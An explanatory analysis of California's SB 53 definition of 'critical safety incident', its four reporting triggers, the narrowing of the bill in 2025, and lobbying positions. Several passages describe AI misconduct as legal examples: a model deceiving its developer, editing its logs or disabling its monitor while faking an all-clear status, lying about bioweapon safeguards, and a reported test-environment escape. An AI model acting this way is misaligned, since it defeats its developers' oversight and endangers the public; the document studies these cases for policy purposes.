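# What California's SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident, and the dispute over it

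## What the law requires developers to report, and how

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a law on the risks of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies it covers must publish documents about their models and may not punish safety staff who warn of serious dangers. They must also report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency.

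The enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with the reasons for requiring reports. One is that authorities need timely information about new dangers to respond to them. Another purpose is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. Better information about what goes wrong should make that choice easier.

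Whether a company has to report depends on how much computing it has used. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers of either size must report incidents, but only those that involve their frontier models. The Legislature encouraged but did not require reports about models under the computing threshold, however capable they are.

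The definition of an incident also leans on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause, in one incident, death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
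- the model, without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than this type of AI model. It also excludes harm caused by a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

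### The four triggers

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of four events, each set out in a numbered clause. An event that fits one clause is reportable even if it fits none of the others.

1. The weights trigger: "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if this "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model.
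2. The catastrophe trigger: "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. The loss-of-control trigger: "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
4. The deception trigger: a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" in order to undermine that company's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

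Under the weights and loss-of-control triggers, an incident is reportable only if somebody has died or suffered bodily injury. One person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. But even a very grave breach need not be reported under these triggers if it hurts nobody. For example, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would owe OES no report under the weights trigger unless someone later used the copy to hurt people and the company found out. It is unclear how a company would trace an injury back to a stolen copy on somebody else's computers.

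The Legislature did not define "loss of control". The closest language is in the law's list of catastrophic risks, which mentions evading the control of a "developer or user" and so suggests that a model can escape either one. Developers have to decide for themselves whether, for example, an AI agent that ignores an instruction to stop is out of control or just malfunctioning.

Only the deception trigger can apply before any harm has occurred, but it is narrow. The model has to deceive its developer, so lying to a customer does not count. The deception also has to show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, a phrase the Legislature did not define with a number or test. For example, a model doing routine coding work inside the company might edit its own activity logs so that a monitoring program will miss something. Under the text, one developer could defend treating this as a sharp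 rise in the risk of a catastrophe, and another could defend treating it as a bug with limited effects.

The law's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception trigger, as METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide from a nonprofit that tests AI models, also notes. If a model escaped during a test and injured someone, the loss-of-control trigger would still apply in full. The exception is also limited to evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the law as one that "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation" OpenAI had been running. But OpenAI was testing hacking skill, and such a test does not obviously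 qualify for the exception.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" differently in its whistleblower protections. Under that definition, a theft of model weights counts if it leads to property damage, even if nobody is injured, and the model does not have to be a frontier model. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. It does not add to what a developer must report.

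### A cyberattack that does $900 million of damage

Suppose an unsupervised frontier model breaks into the networks of several banks and destroys data and equipment worth $900 million, but no one is hurt. Must the developer report the incident to the state?

An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the kinds of conduct listed under the catastrophe trigger, but the damage must exceed $1 billion, and here it fell $100 million short. The model may well have escaped its developer's control, but the loss-of-control trigger requires a death or an injury, and there was none. The weights trigger isn't met for the same reason, and also because nobody accessed or altered the weights. Under the remaining trigger, deception, the developer must report the incident to OES only if the model misled it in order to escape, rather than simply finding an unsecured way out, and did so in a way that showed a materially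 higher catastrophic risk.

The more natural reading is that a risk of more than $1 billion in damage has materialized only once the damage passes that sum, and a company's lawyers would probably advise accordingly. One could argue for a wider reading, in which a $900 million attack is a billion-dollar risk that materialized on a slightly smaller scale than it might have. The Legislature also instructed courts to construe the act liberally.

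Small changes to the case show where the edges are:

- If the banks' shares also lost $5 billion in value, nothing would change, because the Legislature excluded lost equity value from property damage. Intangible property does count, so the worth of the destroyed data belongs in the total.
- Two separate attacks of $600 million each would not add up to one of $1.2 billion, since the damage must arise from a single incident.
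- If human hackers directed the model closely throughout, even $2 billion of damage might not count, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human supervision.
- If the attack also cut power to a hospital and injured one patient, the developer would have to report it, provided that the model was out of control. If the model was obediently carrying out a criminal's orders, it is hard to say that anyone had lost control of it.

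### From discovery to report

Under the signed law, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, although a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly gave the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. A developer that takes six months to notice an incident is still on time if it reports within 15 days of noticing. However, large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Smaller frontier developers don't have to do this.

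The developer then decides whether the event fits a trigger, and no outside body checks that decision before the deadline passes. If the banks' estimates in the $900 million case later rose above $1 billion, the event would presumably become a critical safety incident at that point, and the 15 days would run from when the developer learned of it.

The report itself can be brief. The California Legislature required OES to set up a reporting mechanism that includes four items:

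- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the company.

These are a minimum, and they do not include the cause of the incident or what the developer has done to prevent another.

Developers and members of the public report incidents to OES through the same secure online portal. OES's web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, provides a link and a QR code for it. The portal also receives the summaries that large frontier developers must send, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The page repeats passages from the law and links to the full bill, but it gives no examples of what does or doesn't count as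 an incident. OES runs the page through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the Governor of California (2026) describes as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence.

A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report but does not have to. A company could file a report with little detail on day 15, find the cause a month later and not disclose it, all without breaking this rule.

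If a critical safety incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. The appropriate authority depends on the danger and need not be OES. For a threatened attack on a water system, it might be the local police or the FBI. The Legislature made the 15-day rule "subject to" this 24-hour rule but did not state whether the urgent notice replaces the report to OES, so a careful developer would send both.

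The 24-hour duty applies only to a critical safety incident, so the event must already fit one of the triggers. If a company learns that thieves have its weights and plan to use them in an attack tomorrow, the danger is imminent, but the theft is not a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. The clause therefore would not require the company to warn anyone, though other laws might, and most companies would surely do so anyway.

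### Who can report, and who can read the reports

Anyone may report a critical safety incident to OES, including an outside researcher or the victim of an attack. OES must review reports from developers, but it "may review" reports from the public and is not required to.

The public cannot obtain these reports through the California Public Records Act, which ordinarily lets people request state documents. The Legislature exempted them on the ground that their contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers state government, noted that the law's transparency measures do not give the public full visibility. OES and the Attorney General may share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety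 or national security. The exemption applies to the state's files, and nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from publishing its own account.

Each year, the Legislature and the Governor will receive an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents OES has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of mandatory reports, gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first summary. Because the summary covers only reviewed incidents, it need not count tips that OES chose not to read.

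OES has given at least one public indication of how it applies the definition. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, 2026, OES official Jonathan Snow testified that the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders have little way to find out, because the reports are confidential and the first summary has not yet been published.

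### Penalties and the federal alternative

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For even the smallest large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The law firm O'Melveny also describes the penalties as falling on large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and has revenue under $500 million would break the law by not reporting an incident, but it would face no fine under SB 53. It would still run some risk, because the whistleblower protections apply at frontier developers of any size, and a safety employee could report the violation to the Attorney General.

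A developer may one day be able to meet California's incident-reporting requirements by following a federal rule. OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to use this route complies with SB 53 by meeting the federal standard, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state could end up hearing about incidents from the federal government or not at all. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Mission Local pointed out, so OES has little to designate for now.

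The Legislature expected some of the law's definitions to become outdated, so it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "critical safety incident". In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced separate state recommendations that would expand incident reporting, but they are not law.

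## How the definition was narrowed between July and September 2025

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill Senator Wiener wrote in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety plans before training, build in a way to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules grounded in evidence about what AI systems can do. He also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models.

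After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The group favored a system in which developers must report incidents and users may, because it expected this mix to yield the most evidence. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 16 hearing, quotes the group as saying that such systems in other fields bring in reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

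Wiener added incident reporting to SB 53 on July 8. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 in May, but the version summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that it then dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Senators first voted on incident reporting when the bill returned to them in September.

### Three versions of the triggers

The definition changed substantially twice after July 8. Wiener agreed to the committee's amendments at the July 16 hearing, and the Assembly rewrote the bill on its floor in early September. The triggers in the September 5 text became law.

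| Trigger | July 8 | July 16 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Same | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk, set at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people; same dollar figure | Same figures, but the harm must come from a single incident and a narrower list of conduct |
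| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Deceiving the developer to undermine its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Same | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Danger threshold (the fifth trigger) | None | A model reaches one of its developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | None |

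The catastrophe trigger was broader in July than in September. The harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and it was enough for the model to assist in a cyberattack. This would have changed the result for two variations on the bank attack described earlier. A pair of $600 million attacks could have counted together if they belonged to one scheme, and a $2 billion attack could have counted even if human hackers closely directed the model throughout.

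The fifth trigger was unusual because it applied when a model reached a danger threshold, even if nothing had gone wrong. A danger threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer plans to take extra precautions. The July 16 amendments required developers to publish their thresholds and to tell the state when a model first reached one. To explain why thresholds mattered, the committee cited warnings already published by two companies. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

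This trigger had its own weaknesses. Developers would have set the thresholds themselves, so a company that set them high would have had less to report. It is also unclear whether "for the first time" meant the first time for each model or for the company. If it meant the company, a developer would have had to report only its first model to cross each threshold.

The fifth trigger entered the printed bill on July 17, the day after the hearing, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA SB53* (2025). It was gone by September 5. The Assembly also amended the bill on September 2, so the trigger could have been deleted on either day. September 5 is more likely because that day's amendments rewrote most of the reporting rules and replaced the "safety and security protocol", the document in which developers were to define their thresholds. The September 2 amendments removed a requirement for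 independent audits but kept the protocol.

### Four invented cases

Suppose that a developer with well over $500 million in revenue has trained a model above the computing threshold, so that all three texts apply to it. Consider four events:

- Stolen weights: hackers copy the model's weights, and nobody is hurt.
- Drained accounts: the model gets out of its developer's control and takes $5 million from strangers' bank accounts.
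- Disabled monitoring: while doing routine work inside the company, the model switches off the program that watches it and makes the program's status page show that all is well.
- Bioweapons threshold: tests show that the model has reached the developer's own danger threshold for help with biological weapons, which no earlier model of the company had done.

| Must the developer report it? | July 8 | July 16 | September 5 |
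|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drained accounts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disabled monitoring | Yes | Yes | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Bioweapons threshold | No | Yes | No |

So the July 16 text covered all four cases, and the text that became law covers one at most.

The July texts also had a problem, because they set no minimum for property damage under the loss-of-control trigger and did not define loss of control. If a shopping agent ignored its instructions and wasted $50 of a customer's money, a cautious company might have felt obliged to report it. Lawmakers could have set a minimum sum. Instead they removed property damage from the trigger, so it no longer covered the $50 mistake or the $5 million theft from the drained accounts.

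In the case of the disabled monitoring, the July definition required the developer to establish only what the model had done and whether it had deceived the company, which engineers could often work out from logs. The September definition also requires the developer to judge how much the episode reveals about the risk of a catastrophe.

The state may still learn from a developer's risk summaries that a model has crossed the bioweapons threshold. A large frontier developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when it releases a new frontier model, and OES receives regular summaries on internal use. But the July 16 text would have required a specific report within 15 days of the discovery, whether or not the company ever released the model.

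### The 24-hour notice

The July 16 amendments also added the 24-hour notice for incidents that put people in imminent danger. The committee had compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting that state's governor's decision, which gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. The committee questioned whether 15 days was fast enough and whether the Attorney General, who would have received the reports under that version of SB 53, could respond quickly to an emergency.

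The final law keeps the 24-hour duty but applies it to fewer emergencies. Under the July 16 text, any theft of model weights was an incident, so a company that learned the thieves were planning a deadly attack would have had to warn someone within a day. The final law doesn't require that warning until the theft has hurt someone.

The committee's own example has the same problem. In July, the committee illustrated the urgent notice with a developer that detects that its model has helped to develop a bioweapon. A second analysis for the September 11 hearing, also titled Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), used the example again. But the catastrophe trigger requires actual harm, which a bioweapon that has not been used has not caused, and the example would not meet the weights or loss-of-control trigger. The September definition therefore seems to cover it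 only if the model had also deceived its developer. The fifth trigger in the July version might have covered it if the discovery showed that the model had reached a danger threshold for the first time.

### Who reports, to whom, and at what cost

The September 2 text still required incident reports to go to the Attorney General, but the September 5 text sent them to OES instead. The Attorney General kept the power to sue, so the duty to file reports is now enforced by a different office from the one that receives them.

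The state's budget estimates did not yet reflect this change when the bill reached its final vote. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeated an estimate that the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for work that included setting up the reporting system, reviewing incident reports and enforcing the law. It gave no figure for OES.

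The amendments also changed which companies must report, and the September text covers more of them than the July 16 text did. On July 8 the duty applied to anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. The July 16 amendments exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less. In September the Assembly raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer to $500 million but extended incident reporting to frontier developers of every size. A frontier start-up with $50 million in revenue, exempt under the July 16 text, would now have to report an incident.

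The range of models covered, by contrast, narrowed. The July text required a covered company to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data, even if the model was well below the computing threshold. The September text limits the duty to frontier models.

Before the September narrowing, the July 16 amendments also broadened the definition by lowering the casualty figure for catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50.

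The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but this matters less than it seems. The July 8 text left the amounts blank. The July 16 amendments filled them in with a scale:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, with 30 days to fix a first violation before any penalty;
- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous in this sense, but not both;
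- up to $1 million for a first violation that was both knowing and dangerous, and up to $10 million for each later one.

In September a single cap of $1 million per violation replaced the scale of penalties. The maximum fell only for companies that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. For a company that unknowingly filed a report late and caused no harm, the maximum rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and the 30-day grace period was removed. A court would presumably impose far less than the maximum in such a case.

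Some smaller changes affected the incident reports. The July 16 amendments exempted them from public records requests, which the July 8 text had not done, and added the annual anonymized summary. By September 5 the bill also required the reporting system to record whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and it allowed developers to amend filed reports.

### The stated reason and the final votes

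According to the committee's September analysis, lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Its list of the main changes includes limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The list does not mention the fifth trigger, so a legislator who relied on it would not have learned that developers no longer had to report crossing a danger threshold.

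CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that the governor's office also helped shape the final amendments, according to Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous attempt, so his office had considerable leverage. Encode's account does not show which changes came from the governor's office, so attributing the new harm requirement to him would be a guess.

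The rewritten definition got a brief public hearing. The Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee on September 8, and the committee heard it three days later. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had returned because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). She allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes apiece. The committee approved the bill 12–1.

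The full Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12, almost certainly by 59–7. LegiScan gives that count, and another tracking page, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists the 59 members who voted yes. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses gives the vote as 45–7 but notes that the roll call was not available.

The Senate then accepted the Assembly's amendments 29–8. September 13 is the better-supported date for the vote. LegiScan lists the roll call under both September 12 and September 13, but its history of the bill gives only September 13, as does FastDemocracy. The discrepancy may come from the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary For 9/12/2025 to 9/13/2025* (2025), which covers both days in one document.

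## What the sponsors, Anthropic, the trade groups and OpenAI wanted

Many of the September changes match requests that trade groups had made in writing over the summer. But in the main public letters, nobody explicitly asked for the harm requirement, which makes an event reportable only if it has caused death or bodily injury. Those letters may be an incomplete record. Companies were complaining mostly in Senator Wiener's office rather than in op-eds, according to Transformer's early September 2025 article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

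### The sponsors

The sponsors of SB 53, meaning the outside groups that promoted the bill in Sacramento, were Encode AI, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. On August 7, 2025, they and about 30 other signatories, including Common Sense Media and the California Federation of Labor Unions, sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter of support, Encode AI's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

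The sponsors argued that large developers had warned of serious risks from their own systems and promised to manage them, yet no law required them to tell anyone when something serious went wrong. They wrote that SB 53 took exactly the reporting approach that Governor Newsom's working group had recommended, with a "tightly defined set" of incidents. They also argued that the bill would cost companies little, because its requirements were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. In a press release about the July amendments, Encode AI (2025) added that turning voluntary commitments into law would make competition fairer.

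The sponsors' case is stronger on who should report than on what they should report. The passage they quoted from the working group is about combining mandatory and voluntary reports and doesn't specify which events should count. The group also valued reports of near misses. The bill text the sponsors praised in August covered several kinds of near miss, including any theft of model weights, but the signed law covers hardly any. The sponsors still backed the bill after lawmakers narrowed it. Their most likely reason is that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier and they preferred a weaker law to a second veto, but this is a guess.

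Wiener called the incidents "carefully defined" before both the July and September hearings, although the definition had changed a great deal in between, so his statements do not help much here.

*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release Senator Scott Wiener's office put out after the bill passed, presented the deception trigger as a world first and gave an example. A developer has built controls to stop its model from helping anyone make a bioweapon. During routine testing, the developer catches the model lying about how well those controls work. The developer has to report the lie if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. This example supports a narrow reading of the law's exception for evaluations, in which deception found during a routine test can be reportable as long as nobody designed the test to bring it out. The release also gave "loss of model control" as an example of a reportable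 incident without mentioning that somebody has to be hurt.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the text with the harm requirement appeared. It was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that powerful AI would arrive before Washington agreed on any. Several leading companies already published safety policies and test results voluntarily. Anthropic's main argument was that, as their models became more powerful, each company would have a growing incentive to cut back its safety and disclosure programs to compete. If the law required all of them to disclose, no company could gain an advantage by stopping.

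The argument applies better to published documents than to incident reports. Anthropic cited its safety policy and its detailed reports on new models as examples of what it already did, but it cited no existing practice of reporting incidents to a government. A company that voluntarily disclosed incidents might well lose customers to a rival that didn't, so a shared duty to report could help there too. However, SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so a company that files one has less to lose.

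Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill, because rules modeled on its own practices would be less expensive for it than for a competitor that disclosed less. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", and he welcomed the bill's distinction between large and small companies. Anthropic had some part in that distinction. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold in July, it noted that Anthropic had recently referred to such a threshold in its own transparency proposal.

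Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, whose precise tests he thought too rigid and likely to go out of date. He thought SB 53 could go further. Anthropic named three areas for improvement:

- the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models;
- developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards;
- regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

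The September amendments had just moved the other way on the last of these by removing the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers. None of the three is about the definition of an incident. Anthropic summarized the reporting duty in one line and did not comment on whether an event should have to injure someone before it counts as an incident, so its endorsement is poor evidence that it wanted the harm requirement.

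### Chamber of Progress

Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, opposed the bill outright. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in July, the group argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that evasion of human control was too abstract to regulate without technical criteria.

The concern is reasonable, because people can disagree in good faith about what a model might enable, while a company can usually establish what its model has done. Chamber of Progress feared that regulators and whistleblowers would use that uncertainty against responsible developers. It worried that companies would then spend their time preparing for hypothetical risks, and that some might move their work out of California.

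The July 8 definition was more concrete than Chamber of Progress's letter suggests. It set minimum figures for casualties and damage, although the letter complained that it lacked objective thresholds. The letter also quoted the words "materially likely", which are not in the definition. The definition used "foreseeable and material risk", which does leave room for judgment. As for evasion of control, the July loss-of-control trigger already required death, injury or damage, so a developer did not have to report what a model might do. The complaint is stronger against the term "loss of control" itself, which the Legislature never defined.

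Chamber of Progress made a plainer mistake when it attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The July 8 text set its threshold at 10^26 operations, not a dollar amount. SB 1047 had used a training cost of $100 million alongside a count of operations. The committee added a $100 million figure to SB 53 on July 16, but it applied to a company's annual revenue. The association may have been reusing comments on an earlier draft, because it said the threshold determined "eligibility for protections", which would suit a bill about whistleblowers.

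The objection still applies to the corrected figure. Chamber of Progress wanted a threshold based on what a model can do and how people use it, and a count of operations measures neither. The working group also thought that computing thresholds, if lawmakers used them at all, worked best as an initial filter.

### The groups that opposed the bill unless amended

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet formally took the position "oppose unless amended", meaning they opposed the bill as written but were open to dropping their opposition if lawmakers changed it. In July they wrote that they expected amendments could resolve their concerns. In September they thanked lawmakers for improving the bill but kept their position. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned then that some groups might not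 have had time to respond to the latest text.

The trade groups found the triggers in the bill's July text vague and confusing because they relied on three overlapping terms: catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capability. They also objected that the capability to "assist in a cyberattack" was not new, since criminals already use ordinary computers and the internet for ransomware attacks that can cause deaths and large losses. They wanted the bill to follow the working group's advice and focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI models add beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already made possible.

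The committee replied that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could combine that information into instructions for making one. It also considered the casualty and damage figures high enough to capture "only the most dire situations". This second point addresses the complaint about catastrophic risk better than the complaint about incidents, because most of the July triggers did not depend on those figures. Lawmakers later granted much of the trade groups' request by merging two of the terms and limiting the cyberattack clause to attacks without meaningful human supervision.

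**Incidents in other people's systems.** The trade groups argued that a model's original developer cannot report an incident in a system it does not control. Companies often adapt models trained by others, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. If a hospital's software supplier modifies a published model, and the modified version gets out of control and injures a patient, the original developer has no access to the supplier's logs and may never hear about the injury.

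Lawmakers did not add the exemption that the trade groups wanted. The final text partly addresses the problem anyway, because the 15 days begin only when a developer discovers an incident, and SB 53 does not expressly require developers to monitor other companies' systems. But if the developer reads about the injured patient in a newspaper, it is unclear whether the modified version is still one of "its" frontier models, or whether reading the story counts as discovery, so the trade groups had good reason to ask for clarification.

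The trade groups wrote that even if 15 days was a reasonable period for reporting an incident, a company might not know all the facts by then. Investigators can take months to work out how an intruder got into a network. However, the report doesn't have to contain much, and New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline.

The September text also allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more. The trade groups repeated their complaint that month in almost the same words, and the passage that the committee reprinted doesn't address this option. They could still argue that it is sometimes hard to decide whether an event qualifies at all, for example when it is uncertain whether the model caused an injury. The option to amend a report doesn't help with that decision.

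The trade groups asked for a "right to cure" of at least 60 days, during which a company could fix a violation without paying a penalty. They wanted the law to encourage compliance rather than punish good-faith mistakes. In September they objected that a paperwork error could cost a company $1 million, though that is the maximum penalty.

A right to cure also works badly for incident reports. The July 16 version gave companies 30 days to cure a first minor violation, starting when the Attorney General notified them, and they could cure a missing document by submitting it. If lawmakers had extended this to 60 days and to every violation, a company could have kept quiet about an incident and filed its report only if the Attorney General found out. A grace period seems much easier to justify for a missing page in a published safety framework.

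This table compares the trade groups' July requests with the September 5 text:

| Request | What lawmakers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the overlapping definitions | Folded "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk" | Mostly met |
| Stop counting a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident | Kept only the single incident | Met |
| Exclude publicly available information, federal operations and minor contributions to harm | Added exclusions for all three, with the federal one limited to lawful activity | Met |
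| Exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats | Kept extortion, theft and cyberattacks, but only without meaningful human supervision | Partly met |
| Limit the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | Removed the power and asked the Department of Technology for recommendations | Met |
| Cover risky models from smaller developers | Extended incident reporting to frontier developers of any revenue, but kept the computing threshold | Partly met |
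| Allow more flexibility for investigations | Kept the 15 days and allowed amended reports | Partly met |
| Exempt developers from incidents in systems that others have modified | Added no exemption | Refused |
| Give companies 60 days to correct violations | Removed even the 30-day period | Refused |
| Enforce only against material failures | Tied the size of the penalty to severity, but kept penalties for any failure to report | Mostly refused |

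In September the trade groups complained that the bill covered models above the computing threshold only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. That revenue limit applied to the requirement to publish safety frameworks, but not to incident reporting.

The table has no row for the harm requirement because the July letter contains no such request. The closest passages are a closing appeal to "focus on actual risks and harms" and a call to eliminate vague triggers. Chamber of Progress came somewhat closer when it objected to judging models by what they might enable. But the July version of the weights trigger was broad, not especially vague. It covered any unauthorized access to the weights, which might have included an employee opening the wrong file. Requiring a death or an injury made the trigger much narrower but did not clarify what counts as unauthorized access.

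### OpenAI's letter to the governor

OpenAI does not appear on the committee's July or September lists of supporters and opponents, but its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on August 11. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name SB 53 or mention incident reporting.

His request was broader. He asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CAISI tests models for abilities that bear on national security. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and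 had committed to working with CAISI, so it would have qualified on both counts.

Lehane's best argument was that some tests of a model require classified information and national security specialists, which a state government does not have. He also wanted to avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules, which he thought would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that the roughly 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures could produce a patchwork of rules. The company also asked California to exempt smaller developers, which find it harder than large firms to pay for compliance.

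Critics doubted that OpenAI wanted federal rules. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage called the letter's stance "very disingenuous", Transformer reported, because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that the company just wanted fewer bills. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds distinguished harmonizing rules from substituting one for another. A state that harmonizes its rules aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork but keeps its power to enforce them. Under Lehane's proposal, California would have accepted a voluntary code or agreement in place of a law it could enforce.

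Wiener's office also said that developers disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU's rules but publicly under SB 53. This difference matters less for incident reports, which SB 53 keeps confidential.

nomadsvagabonds conceded that a strong federal framework would be better than a patchwork of state laws, and that California should not run tests involving classified threats. But the state needs no classified expertise to require a report when something goes wrong. Lehane's argument about expertise is therefore a good reason to leave some testing to CAISI, and a weak one for excusing developers from telling California about incidents.

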